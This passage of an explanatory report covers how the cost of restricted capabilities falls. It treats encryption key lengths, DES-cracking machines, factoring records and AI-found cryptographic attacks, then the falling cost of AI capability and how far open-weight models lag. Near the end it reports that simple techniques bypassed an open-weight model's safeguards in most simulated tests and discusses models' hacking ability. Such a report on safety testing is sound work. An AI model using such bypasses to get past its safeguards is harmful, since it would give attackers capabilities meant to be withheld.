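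Officials most needed to know whether a weapons laboratory could get a handful of suitable machines, and they could not have learned this from either law. The answer depended on resellers, foreign enforcement and the ease of adding processors, as well as on price. Officials could use a forecast of chip performance to estimate roughly when such a machine would become cheap to build. To estimate when an excluded buyer could get one, they also needed manufacturers' launch plans, sales by performance level and evidence from the second-hand market. The 1995 study had only part of this information, and the 2001 report had almost none.

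## Forecasts of when encryption keys become cheap to break

The fast computers that export officials tried to control are also useful for breaking ciphers. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but an attacker with enough computing power can try every key. Advice on key length is therefore a forecast of when an attacker will be able to afford to do this. Its writers choose an attacker and a year, and recommend a key long enough that the attacker still won't be able to afford to break it in that year.

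### Why each extra bit doubles the work

A key is a string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so a key of b bits has 2^b possible values. In an exhaustive key search, the attacker tries one value after another and on average finds the right one halfway through. If testing one key costs p, the average cost of finding a key is

C = 2^(b−1) · p

Each bit added to a key doubles the cost of trying every possible key, so ten more bits multiply it by about 1,000. An attacker can divide the search among any number of machines, so twice as many machines find the key in half the time at the same total cost. An attacker who can afford only a tenth of a full search still has a one-in-ten chance of finding the key.

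If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, each extra bit in a key adds 18 months to the time before it becomes cheap to break. Planners usually can't control the cost of a restricted technology, but a cipher's designer can raise the cost of breaking it at little expense to the user. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, note that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

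Governments restricted encryption itself. In 1995 the United States generally limited the keys in exported mass-market software to 40 bits. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, allowed keys of up to 64 bits without a licence in mass-market products and up to 56 bits in more specialised ones. Such limits go out of date as computing gets cheaper, much as the limits on computer speed did. An outdated limit on key length also exposes users of the exported product, because more attackers can afford to read their messages.

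Codebreaking differs from most restricted technologies because the main barrier has been cost. Anyone who intercepts a message can attack it with ordinary computers, without a licence or a willing supplier. An attacker can also record a message today and break it when computing is cheaper, so the key has to resist attack for as long as the message must stay secret.

### Seven cryptographers' advice in 1996

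Blaze and colleagues estimated what different attackers could do with the technology of late 1995. Their main example was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher with a 56-bit key.

| Attacker | Budget | Tool | Time for a 40-bit key | Time for a 56-bit key | Length needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | $400 | Programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
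| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

Some attackers needed no budget. Two French students had recently broken a 40-bit key in a few days using idle time on their school's computers.

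The intelligence agency in the table could break a DES key about four million times as fast as the small business. Its budget was 30,000 times larger, and each dollar bought about 130 times as much speed because the agency could pay engineers to design custom chips. At one doubling every 18 months, a small business that kept using programmable chips would match the agency's 1995 speed about 33 years later. A planner should therefore expect rich and poor attackers to differ in cost, C, as well as budget, B.

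Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for protection in 1995. The agency would need about 70 days and $19 million to find such a key. To protect data for 20 years, they added 14 bits for the expected 13 doublings of computing power and rounded the total up to 90. On their assumptions, a $300 million machine in 2016 would take seven to eight months to find a 90-bit key.

### A formula for any year

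Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this kind of advice into a general model around 2000. They started from a year in which users still trusted a known cipher. The US government introduced DES in 1977 and planned to review it every five years, so they assumed that it was adequate for commercial use until 1982. They also assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, which has the same effect as budget growth in the earlier waiting-time formula. The first assumption requires 12/18 of a bit a year and the second 1/10, so the key length for a given year is

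bits = 56 + (12/18 + 1/10) × (year − 1982) = 56 + 0.767 × (year − 1982)

For 2000 this gives 56 + 0.767 × 18 = 69.8, or 70 bits after rounding up. For 2026 it gives 56 + 0.767 × 44 = 89.7, or 90 bits. By the same formula, a 64-bit key was adequate only until 1992, so keys at the Wassenaar limit for mass-market products had been inadequate for six years when governments agreed on that limit.

The formula gives 67 bits for 1996, eight fewer than Blaze and colleagues recommended, although both assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months. Most of the difference comes from the attackers they assumed. Lenstra and Verheul wanted to match the commercial security of 1982, and acknowledged that some organisations could already afford to break DES then. Blaze and colleagues wanted to keep out an intelligence agency with $300 million. At that doubling rate, eight bits correspond to 12 years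 of progress in computing, so the choice of attacker matters as much here as it does for other restrictions.

The forecast also depends on the assumed pace of progress. The formula would give about 82 bits for 2026 if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, and about 104 if it doubled every year. Lenstra's later chapter *Key Lengths* leaves out budget growth and uses a simpler rule, in which the required key length grows by two-thirds of a bit a year. Under that rule, an 80-bit key is adequate until 2018, compared with 2013 in the original model.

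A designer does not need to settle these disagreements, because a 128-bit key covers all of them with little extra computation. Few other planners can add decades of protection so easily. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) reproduces European advice to use 128 bits until 2026 and 256 bits after that. The original formula would make 128 bits adequate until about 2075, though Lenstra thought it would "stretch the imagination" to use the simpler rule beyond 2050.

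### What it cost to break DES

The long record of designs for DES-breaking machines can be used to check the 18-month assumption. The designs can be compared in dollar-days, the price of a machine multiplied by the days it takes to find a key, because a machine that costs half as much and takes twice as long is equally efficient. The last column of the table starts from the 1980 estimate and halves it every 18 months. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

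| Year | Machine | Price | Time per key | Dollar-days | Forecast from 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | First proposal | $20 million | 12 hours | 10 million | – |
| 1980 | Corrected estimate | $50 million | 2 days | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| 1998 | Deep Crack (built) | $130,000 | 112 hours | 610,000 | 24,000 |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA (built) | $10,000 | 6.4 days | 64,000 | 600 |

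The forecast was close to Wiener's design, but the two machines that were built cost far more per key than it predicted. The 1998 machine was about seven years behind the forecast and the 2006 machine about ten. (Smart and Thomé give $200,000 and 22 hours for the 1998 machine, which would put it between four and five years behind, but 22 hours may be the time of one lucky search.) One explanation for the 1998 machine's lag, reported by Lenstra and Verheul, is that the project was so small that each doubling of its budget would have quadrupled its performance. The 1980 estimate was for a machine that cost hundreds of times more.

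Blaze and colleagues made a much better forecast for 2006 because they based it on programmable chips, the kind COPACOBANA used. They started from chips that anyone could buy in 1995 and predicted that, ten years later, $10,000 worth of such chips would find a DES key in less than a week. COPACOBANA cost about $10,000 and took 6.4 days.

Unpublished machines may be much cheaper than the public ones. Lenstra and Verheul retell a story that, after Wiener presented the 1993 design at a conference, someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the price. If the story is true, someone could break DES in 1988 for about a twentieth of the forecast cost, more than six years ahead of the trend. The story is hearsay, but a planner who wants to keep out an intelligence agency can't rely on the public record alone.

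The cost per key also depends on whether the attacker rents computers or invests in hardware. Renting enough ordinary computers from Amazon to find a DES key cost about $14,700 in 2012 and $4,500 in 2018, according to estimates that Smart and Thomé cite. The price fell 18% a year, a rate that halves it in three and a half years. Even in 2018 it was more than 100 times the $38 per key that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for custom chips in 1995, but reaching $38 required a $300,000 investment and three years of continuous use. An attacker with many targets can spread that investment across them. Around 2006, researchers estimated that after a week of preparation on a $12,000 device, a $12 chip could break any DES key in half an hour.

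Demand for another product can also pay for developing suitable chips. In 2020 the computers that maintain the digital currency Bitcoin were performing about 2^66 calculations a second, using chips made only for that purpose. If equally powerful machines could test keys at that rate, they would find the 86-bit key that Lenstra and Verheul recommended for 2020 in about six days, but a 128-bit key would take them some 70 billion years. Few attackers could afford so many machines, so the six-day figure does not make the recommendation wrong. But a forecaster who tracked only codebreaking equipment would have missed the largest source of experience in building similar chips.

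### Factoring records

DES is a symmetric cipher, meaning that the sender and the receiver share one key. RSA, the best-known public-key system, lets anyone encrypt a message with a published number n, the product of two large prime numbers. Someone who can factor n, which means finding those primes, can read the message. The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes a number of steps roughly proportional to

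exp(1.92 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3))

The work of factoring grows much more slowly with key length than the work of an exhaustive search, so RSA needs much longer keys. Doubling the work of factoring a 512-bit number takes about 18 more bits, compared with one more bit for an exhaustive search. Longer RSA keys also slow down the user's own computers, so a designer can't add a huge safety margin with almost no loss of speed.

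Lenstra and Verheul listed about 15 advances in factoring methods since the early 1970s, which together had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had. They therefore assumed that better methods would halve the work of factoring every 18 months, in addition to the fall in the price of computing. When budget growth is included, the work attackers can afford, measured by the 1999 method, grows by a factor of 2.7 (1.43 bits) a year. The recommended RSA key grows from 952 bits in 2000 to 2,236 bits in 2026.

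Public factoring records provide a rough check on Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions. Researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number in August 1999, a 768-bit one in December 2009 and an 829-bit one in February 2020. Applied to the 1999 record, the assumptions imply that 768 bits would be reached in mid-2008, only a year and a half too early, and 829 bits in early 2010, ten years too early. They also imply a record of about 1,200 bits by 2020. By the formula above, the 2009 record required about 6,000 times as much work as the 1999 record, but the 2020 record required only about six times as much as the 2009 record.

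Possible causes of the slowdown include slower progress in hardware or methods and less interest in setting records. The records also depend on how much computer time researchers can get. In 1994, for example, more than 600 volunteers helped to factor a 129-digit number. Lenstra and Verheul meant their key sizes to be cautious and never assumed that public records showed what a secret agency could do. Their 1,881-bit key size for 2020 was longer than needed to resist the public record factorizations, but it made encryption slower.

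Estimates of the present cost can be as uncertain as the trend. One estimate from the early 2000s was that TWIRL, a proposed machine, could factor a 1,024-bit number in a year for $1.1 million. A 2005 estimate for SHARK, a rival design, was $200 million. If costs halve every 18 months, that gap equals about 11 years of progress. Smart and Thomé report that nobody ever built TWIRL.

Smart and Thomé also point to the 1978 paper that introduced RSA, which estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century of computing time. Researchers did it in 1988. Doubling computing power every 18 months would have cut the time needed to about one year by then, even without a better method or the use of several computers at once. Anyone who read the estimate as a forecast of how long a key would stay secure would have wrongly assumed that the cost of computing would not fall.

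### When a better method appears

The cost of breaking a cipher is the number of steps multiplied by the price of each step. Hardware trends help forecast the price, but a discovery can suddenly reduce the number of steps. A discovery that cuts the work by 26 bits lowers the cost as much as 39 years of hardware progress would.

Chipmakers use Moore's law in their planning, but Lenstra points out that nothing similar controls the pace of discovery in codebreaking. Factoring methods improved fairly steadily because many separate advances contributed, much as AI software has steadily become more efficient. Attacks on other systems can barely improve for years until one new idea breaks the system. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make any popular system much weaker, citing knapsack ciphers, which a new attack broke in the 1980s.

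A later collapse affected one family of systems that rely on discrete logarithms, a problem related to factoring. These systems use fields of characteristic two, and the main method for breaking them dated from 1984 and had improved only slightly by the start of 2013. That February a researcher solved a 1,778-bit case, far above the previous record. By May the record was 6,168 bits, and in June another team published a method for which the work grows far more slowly as keys get longer. Smart and Thomé write that a whole area of cryptography based on these fields "had been destroyed" within a year. The slow progress before 2013 would have led a forecaster to predict that these systems would stay secure for a long time.

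Cryptographers sometimes find a weakness in a method years before anyone breaks it. In 1996 they found one in MD5, a widely used method for making short fingerprints of files, eight years before it was completely broken. Many organisations ignored the advice to stop using MD5, and in 2012 the Flame malware exploited its flaws to attack Microsoft systems.

AI has recently made such discoveries too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system designed to resist quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, and that the AI model developed and verified it in about 60 hours. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and Anthropic says the attack affects no system in use. But according to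 CyberScoop, HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore its security, which would remove much of its appeal.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and structured ones have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to replace systems such as RSA, are based on structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(O(log n)) for a fixed number of structured components, each of size n. With the simplest formula of this type, n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2^17, compared with 2^256 if the work grew as 2^n.

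The reviewers found that the algorithm does not break the US standards. It needs vastly more computation against them than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only when the parameter n is extremely large, while standardised lattice systems use values of 256, 512 or 1,024. An attacker would use whichever method needs the least computation, so the discovery has not yet reduced the cost of breaking the standards.

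That could change, since CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make the standards cheaper to break. No price trend can help predict when such an improvement will come. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says it remains confident in its standards, but that projections urgently need re-evaluating because AI tools are advancing so quickly. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies have told US officials of non-public discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though the officials see no "immediate and widespread threat".

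Quantum computers are another reason official advice is no longer mainly to add bits each year. Shor's 1994 algorithm would let a large enough quantum computer factor RSA numbers quickly, and Lenstra and Verheul explicitly left this out of their model. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to replace vulnerable systems altogether.

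A designer can allow for discoveries by treating them as a separate risk. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a way to break a system whatever its key length, the chance of failure over 20 years is 18%, and a longer key doesn't reduce it. The 1% is an illustration, because the history of one cipher is weak evidence of the chance of a breakthrough against another.

CIRG recommends combining two systems that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had an 18% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be about 3%. The true chance could be higher, because the same AI model might find weaknesses in both. CIRG also recommends designing products so that their makers can replace a cipher quickly, but a replacement cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

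## The falling cost of a given level of AI capability

AI developers find better methods much more regularly than codebreakers do, so the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, and that computation keeps getting cheaper as processors improve. The date when an excluded actor can afford that level also depends on whether it trains its own model, pays to use somebody else's, or downloads one whose developer has published the weights (the trained parameters).

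Training is a single large expense, while running a model costs a little for every task. Published weights are free, but the actor still has to run the model, so it must wait until the weights are released and it can afford to run them. The affordability date is the earliest date on which the actor can take any of these routes.

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of training and running a model, and better algorithms do the same by reducing the number of operations. A developer can also imitate a stronger model by training a new one on its answers, a method known as distillation. This saves on training because somebody else has already paid to reach that level of capability, and the new model can be smaller and cheaper to run. Published weights are already free, so for them all three methods shorten the wait for a release.

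### Training a model to a fixed level

Pilz and colleagues combine hardware and algorithms in one formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training computation, f_h converts that money into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Both functions improve over time, so the same performance costs less.

In their example from image recognition, the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They also cite estimates that operations per dollar doubled about every two years and that the operations needed for this task halved every nine months. Together, those rates imply a 161-fold fall in cost over four years, close to the actual fall of just over 200-fold. The actual fall was equivalent to a tenfold drop about every 1.7 years.

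For language models, a 2024 analysis led by Anson Ho estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by varying the components of a small language model and measuring how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, all the improvements they tested cut the computation only 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test raised the total to 76-fold.

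They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computation to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction from switching to transformers. A better balance between model size and training data gives another 3.7-fold reduction, and smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slopes would change the result considerably.

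A planner needs to know how the cost of a capability level changes after somebody first reaches it. Most of the 3,360-fold saving doesn't show this, because it comes from a comparison with an LSTM trained on a 2023 budget, which never existed. At a much smaller scale of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the same period. If algorithms keep improving at that rate and processors improve by 49% a year, Epoch AI's recent average, training would become ten times cheaper in a little over three years. With the same processor improvement, it would take 1.6 years if algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, as the 2024 analysis found. Neither algorithmic rate includes the reasoning methods developers have introduced since 2023, so the shorter estimate is safer to plan on.

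Comparing the training costs of real models requires a common scale of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. Fitting all the scores together gives each model a single number, even if two models never took the same test. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number hides some differences, and Claude models, for example, do better on one coding test than their overall capability would predict.

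On this index, Epoch AI gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a score of 142.0 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 a score of 142.2. It estimates that training them took 3.3 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^24 operations, so DeepSeek reached the same level three months later with about an eighth of the computation. That difference is too large to be explained by three months of general progress. Some developers are more efficient than others, estimates for closed models are uncertain, and imitation may account for part of the gap. The difference is therefore not a reliable basis for an annual rate, but a planner who uses the leading company's training cost for C could start from a figure several times too high.

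### Running a model at a fixed level

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI tracked the price of matching earlier models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

Those rates come from fitted lines. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in March 2023, and in December 2024 the small model Phi 4 beat its science score at $0.12 per million. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o on the same questions and is based on four models released within seven months. Epoch AI notes that the fastest falls were all recent and might not continue.

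The price of a token can also fall while the price of an answer rises, because newer models often reason at length before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the price of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Using data from April 2024 to October 2025, they related the logarithm of this price to the date and the model's score, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. On science and mathematics benchmarks, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On a software engineering benchmark they had only 21 prices, too few to establish that the price of a given score had fallen.

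Part of this fall could come from competition, which reduces profit margins. To isolate technical progress, the team separately analyzed models with published weights. Any company can host these, so their price should stay close to the cost of running them. The team divided the fall in these models' prices by the improvement in hardware and attributed the remainder, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms.

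*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a slower decline. Token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, and they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These halving times track the price per token within a class of model, so they probably miss much of the saving for a buyer who wants a fixed level of capability and can move to a cheaper class as models improve.

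| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Wait for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slowest milestones | 9-fold | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level in science | 40-fold | 7 to 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science and mathematics | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores | 31-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest science scores | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
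| Du, economy models | 1.9-fold | 3.7 years |
| Du, mid-tier models | 1.6-fold | 5.1 years |

Prices have fallen fastest for capabilities close to the best available, and a capability worth restricting is usually among these when the restriction begins. A planner who estimated μ from older, easier levels could therefore expect a tenfold fall in price to take four years when it might take eight months. The rate may well slow later, as it seems to have done for levels that models passed long ago.

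Prices for hacking tasks also vary widely between models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed similarly five months later, cost $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, which performed similarly four months later, cost $6.12. The open-weight model was about 45 times cheaper in the first pair but only 2.5 times cheaper in the second, so the time between models explains little of the difference. These ratios cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, and may not hold for harder ones.

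The falling cost of a given level of capability does not make the newest capabilities cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a benchmark on each new generation of models had stayed flat or risen, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. An actor that always needs the best model available therefore gains little from the falling cost of older capabilities.

### Waiting for published weights

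Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between each open-weight model's release and the release of the closed model it matches. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index from January to May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as slightly wider than the lag of about three months in October 2025.

For hacking, the lag was longer but had narrowed. AISI put it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. It tested each model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the network attacks. AISI gives less weight to the network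 result because it had fewer of those tests.

The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. It also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. This second lag is more relevant to an individual who wants to run a model at home, unobserved.

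The largest open-weight models are far too large to run on home equipment. Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). If each parameter takes one byte, the model would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, those chips would cost about $900,000. Most users would rent the chips or pay a hosting company by the token, but an actor who must avoid dealing with such companies would have to buy the chips.

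A lag of four months means that closed models reached the best open-weight model's score four months ago, not that open-weight models will match today's best model in four months. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the best closed model that April scored 159.4, and how long open-weight models would take to reach that score depended on future progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction with another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score. By then, the best closed model scored 60.

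The scores are imprecise too. The range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in practice.

The lag before a capability becomes available in free weights has stayed within months because several companies, most of them Chinese, have chosen to give away their best models. Neither Wright's law nor Moore's law covers that choice. If the companies stopped, the wait for free weights could become indefinite even as the cost of training kept falling.

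### Scaling laws and experience curves

AI researchers often use "scaling law" to mean a power law that closely resembles Wright's but relates a single model's error to the resources its developer used to train it. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the part of a transformer's error that more training can remove is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093. Doubling the computation therefore removes about 6% of that part.

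Unlike an experience curve, a scaling law by itself does not imply that a given level of capability becomes cheaper as developers train more models. With the same algorithm, a new developer needs the same number of operations to reach a given error, no matter how many models others have trained.

A planner can use a scaling law to estimate how steeply cost rises with capability. With an exponent of 0.093, reducing the removable error by another 10% takes 3.1 times as much computation. If a government misjudges the dangerous level by that much, its estimate of C is wrong by a factor of about three. At the pace of the ImageNet example, that mistake would move the affordability date by about ten months.

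Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, explains why such different processes can produce similar curves. If a learner masters each situation the first time it appears, its error is the chance that the next situation is new. When there are K equally common situations, that chance shrinks by the same fraction at every step, to (1 − 1/K)^t after t steps, an exponential fall. If a few situations are common and a great many are rare, the learner masters the common ones quickly and then improves ever more slowly, and the error follows a power law.

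The shape of the curve depends mainly on the task, and Novikov warns that little can be inferred from it about how the learner works. The same caution applies to cost curves.

### What would count as production

Wright's law needs a count of cumulative production. AI has several candidates, of which tokens served are the closest to units sold. Companies that serve more tokens have more reason to make each one cheaper and more chances to learn how. But people also use more tokens because they are cheap, so a count of tokens has the same problem as the count of DNA bases read. Longer chains of reasoning also add tokens without completing more tasks. And when demand exceeds supply, as Epoch AI estimates it does now, more use may raise prices for a time.

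The evidence for training computation is better. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computation, rather than time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. The computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency in their reconstruction grew 2.1-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms gives an exponent of 0.53, or a learning rate of 31%. However, Sahal's identity implies that any two quantities growing at steady rates would give such an exponent.

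Their argument also concerns the size of each training run, not the total computation across all runs. Training a thousand small models would add a lot to that total without producing the gains that appear only at large scale. Mishina similarly found that a bomber factory's efficiency depended on its highest monthly output rather than on the total number of planes it had built. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms. A cap on the largest runs could therefore delay new levels of capability, but it would do much less to keep the cost high for capabilities that smaller runs can reach.

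Research effort is probably closest to the real cause, as it was for the specialty chemicals whose costs fell because their manufacturer studied them. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), economists usually attribute to algorithms the part of AI progress that training computation does not explain, then relate that part to the amount of research. They use the result to predict how fast algorithms would improve if AI did the research. The paper argues that this model is wrong because algorithms have improved mostly at large scales. In its extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only while developers have enough training computation to use them, so more research alone would eventually stop raising capability. Research effort is also hard to count, since companies keep much of it secret and the number of researchers becomes a worse measure as AI does more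 of their work.

None of these counts has yet been shown to forecast better than time does. Gundlach and colleagues used computation to explain past gains but did not test whether it would have predicted later ones better than time. The price trends in the table depend only on time. Time also works well for forecasting capability itself. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67, even though they calculated the scores without using dates or computation. That steady improvement could end if training budgets stopped growing, so budgets are worth watching even when the forecast is based on time.

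### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs widen access, but they also help the richest developers by raising what any fixed budget can achieve, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on training and a follower spends $1 million, and that efficiency improves 3.6-fold a year, the combined rate from their two image-recognition estimates. The follower reaches the leader's present level in about 3.6 years. By then, the leader's $100 million buys training that would cost $10 billion today.

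Leaders have also been raising their budgets. If the leader's spending doubles every two years, a pace that Pilz and colleagues cite, its lead grows. The follower will need another five years, instead of 3.6, to match a level that the leader first reaches five years from now.

Large developers are therefore likely to be the first to discover most dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should focus on overseeing these developers, and that the developers should use their lead to prepare defences. A company with a stronger model can look for weaknesses in software before weaker models can exploit them. There may still be little warning, because a useful or dangerous ability can appear abruptly even when measured performance rises smoothly.

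This advantage has limits. Followers catch up once better performance no longer brings practical benefits, as they did with programs for reading handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Some fields may also favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

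Their basic model assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods and that everyone trains their own models. The first assumption fails when developers keep methods secret or when algorithms work best at large scale, and in both cases small developers fall further behind. The second fails when developers publish model weights, which helps small developers catch up. The follower in the example would need years to train its own model, but it may be able to download an equivalent within months.

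### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could turn a software flaw into a working attack on its own, and gave access only to selected organisations. The company expected other models to acquire this ability and wanted defenders to have a head start, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

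By June, Anthropic had become willing to offer such a model to the public, but the two months between these events do not measure a fall in cost. Anthropic had already paid to train Mythos Preview and was running it for its partners in April. Another company with the same costs might have released it on the first day or never. A forecast of affordability based on those two months would describe only Anthropic's policy.

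The June release also may not have given attackers the capability. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models that had safeguards. The restriction lasts for the people Anthropic meant to exclude until a comparable model is available without effective safeguards.

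Estimates of that date differ. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September, about five months after the announcement, that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". They were referring to GLM-5.3, which they say is strong at building complete attacks, though they do not claim it equals Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer. CAISI, a US government testing centre, had judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, to be still well below the strongest closed American models.

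In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so if Barry counted back from the model's release, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of mid-March at the latest. Mythos Preview appeared after that, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up with it.

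*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) gives the clearest evidence of a match. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level in AISI's tests. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as the Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, open-weight models took about seven months to match the Preview.

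A forecast from the trend would have overestimated how much time defenders had. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend. If open-weight models had stayed on the trend, with the usual lag of four to seven months reported by AISI, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it at least four months earlier. Adding the usual lag to April would have given a date between August and November 2026, which was close. However, AISI had warned in July that the lag could not be used to predict when open-weight models would repeat this jump. This is only one case, measured with different tests, so it cannot show which method is better.

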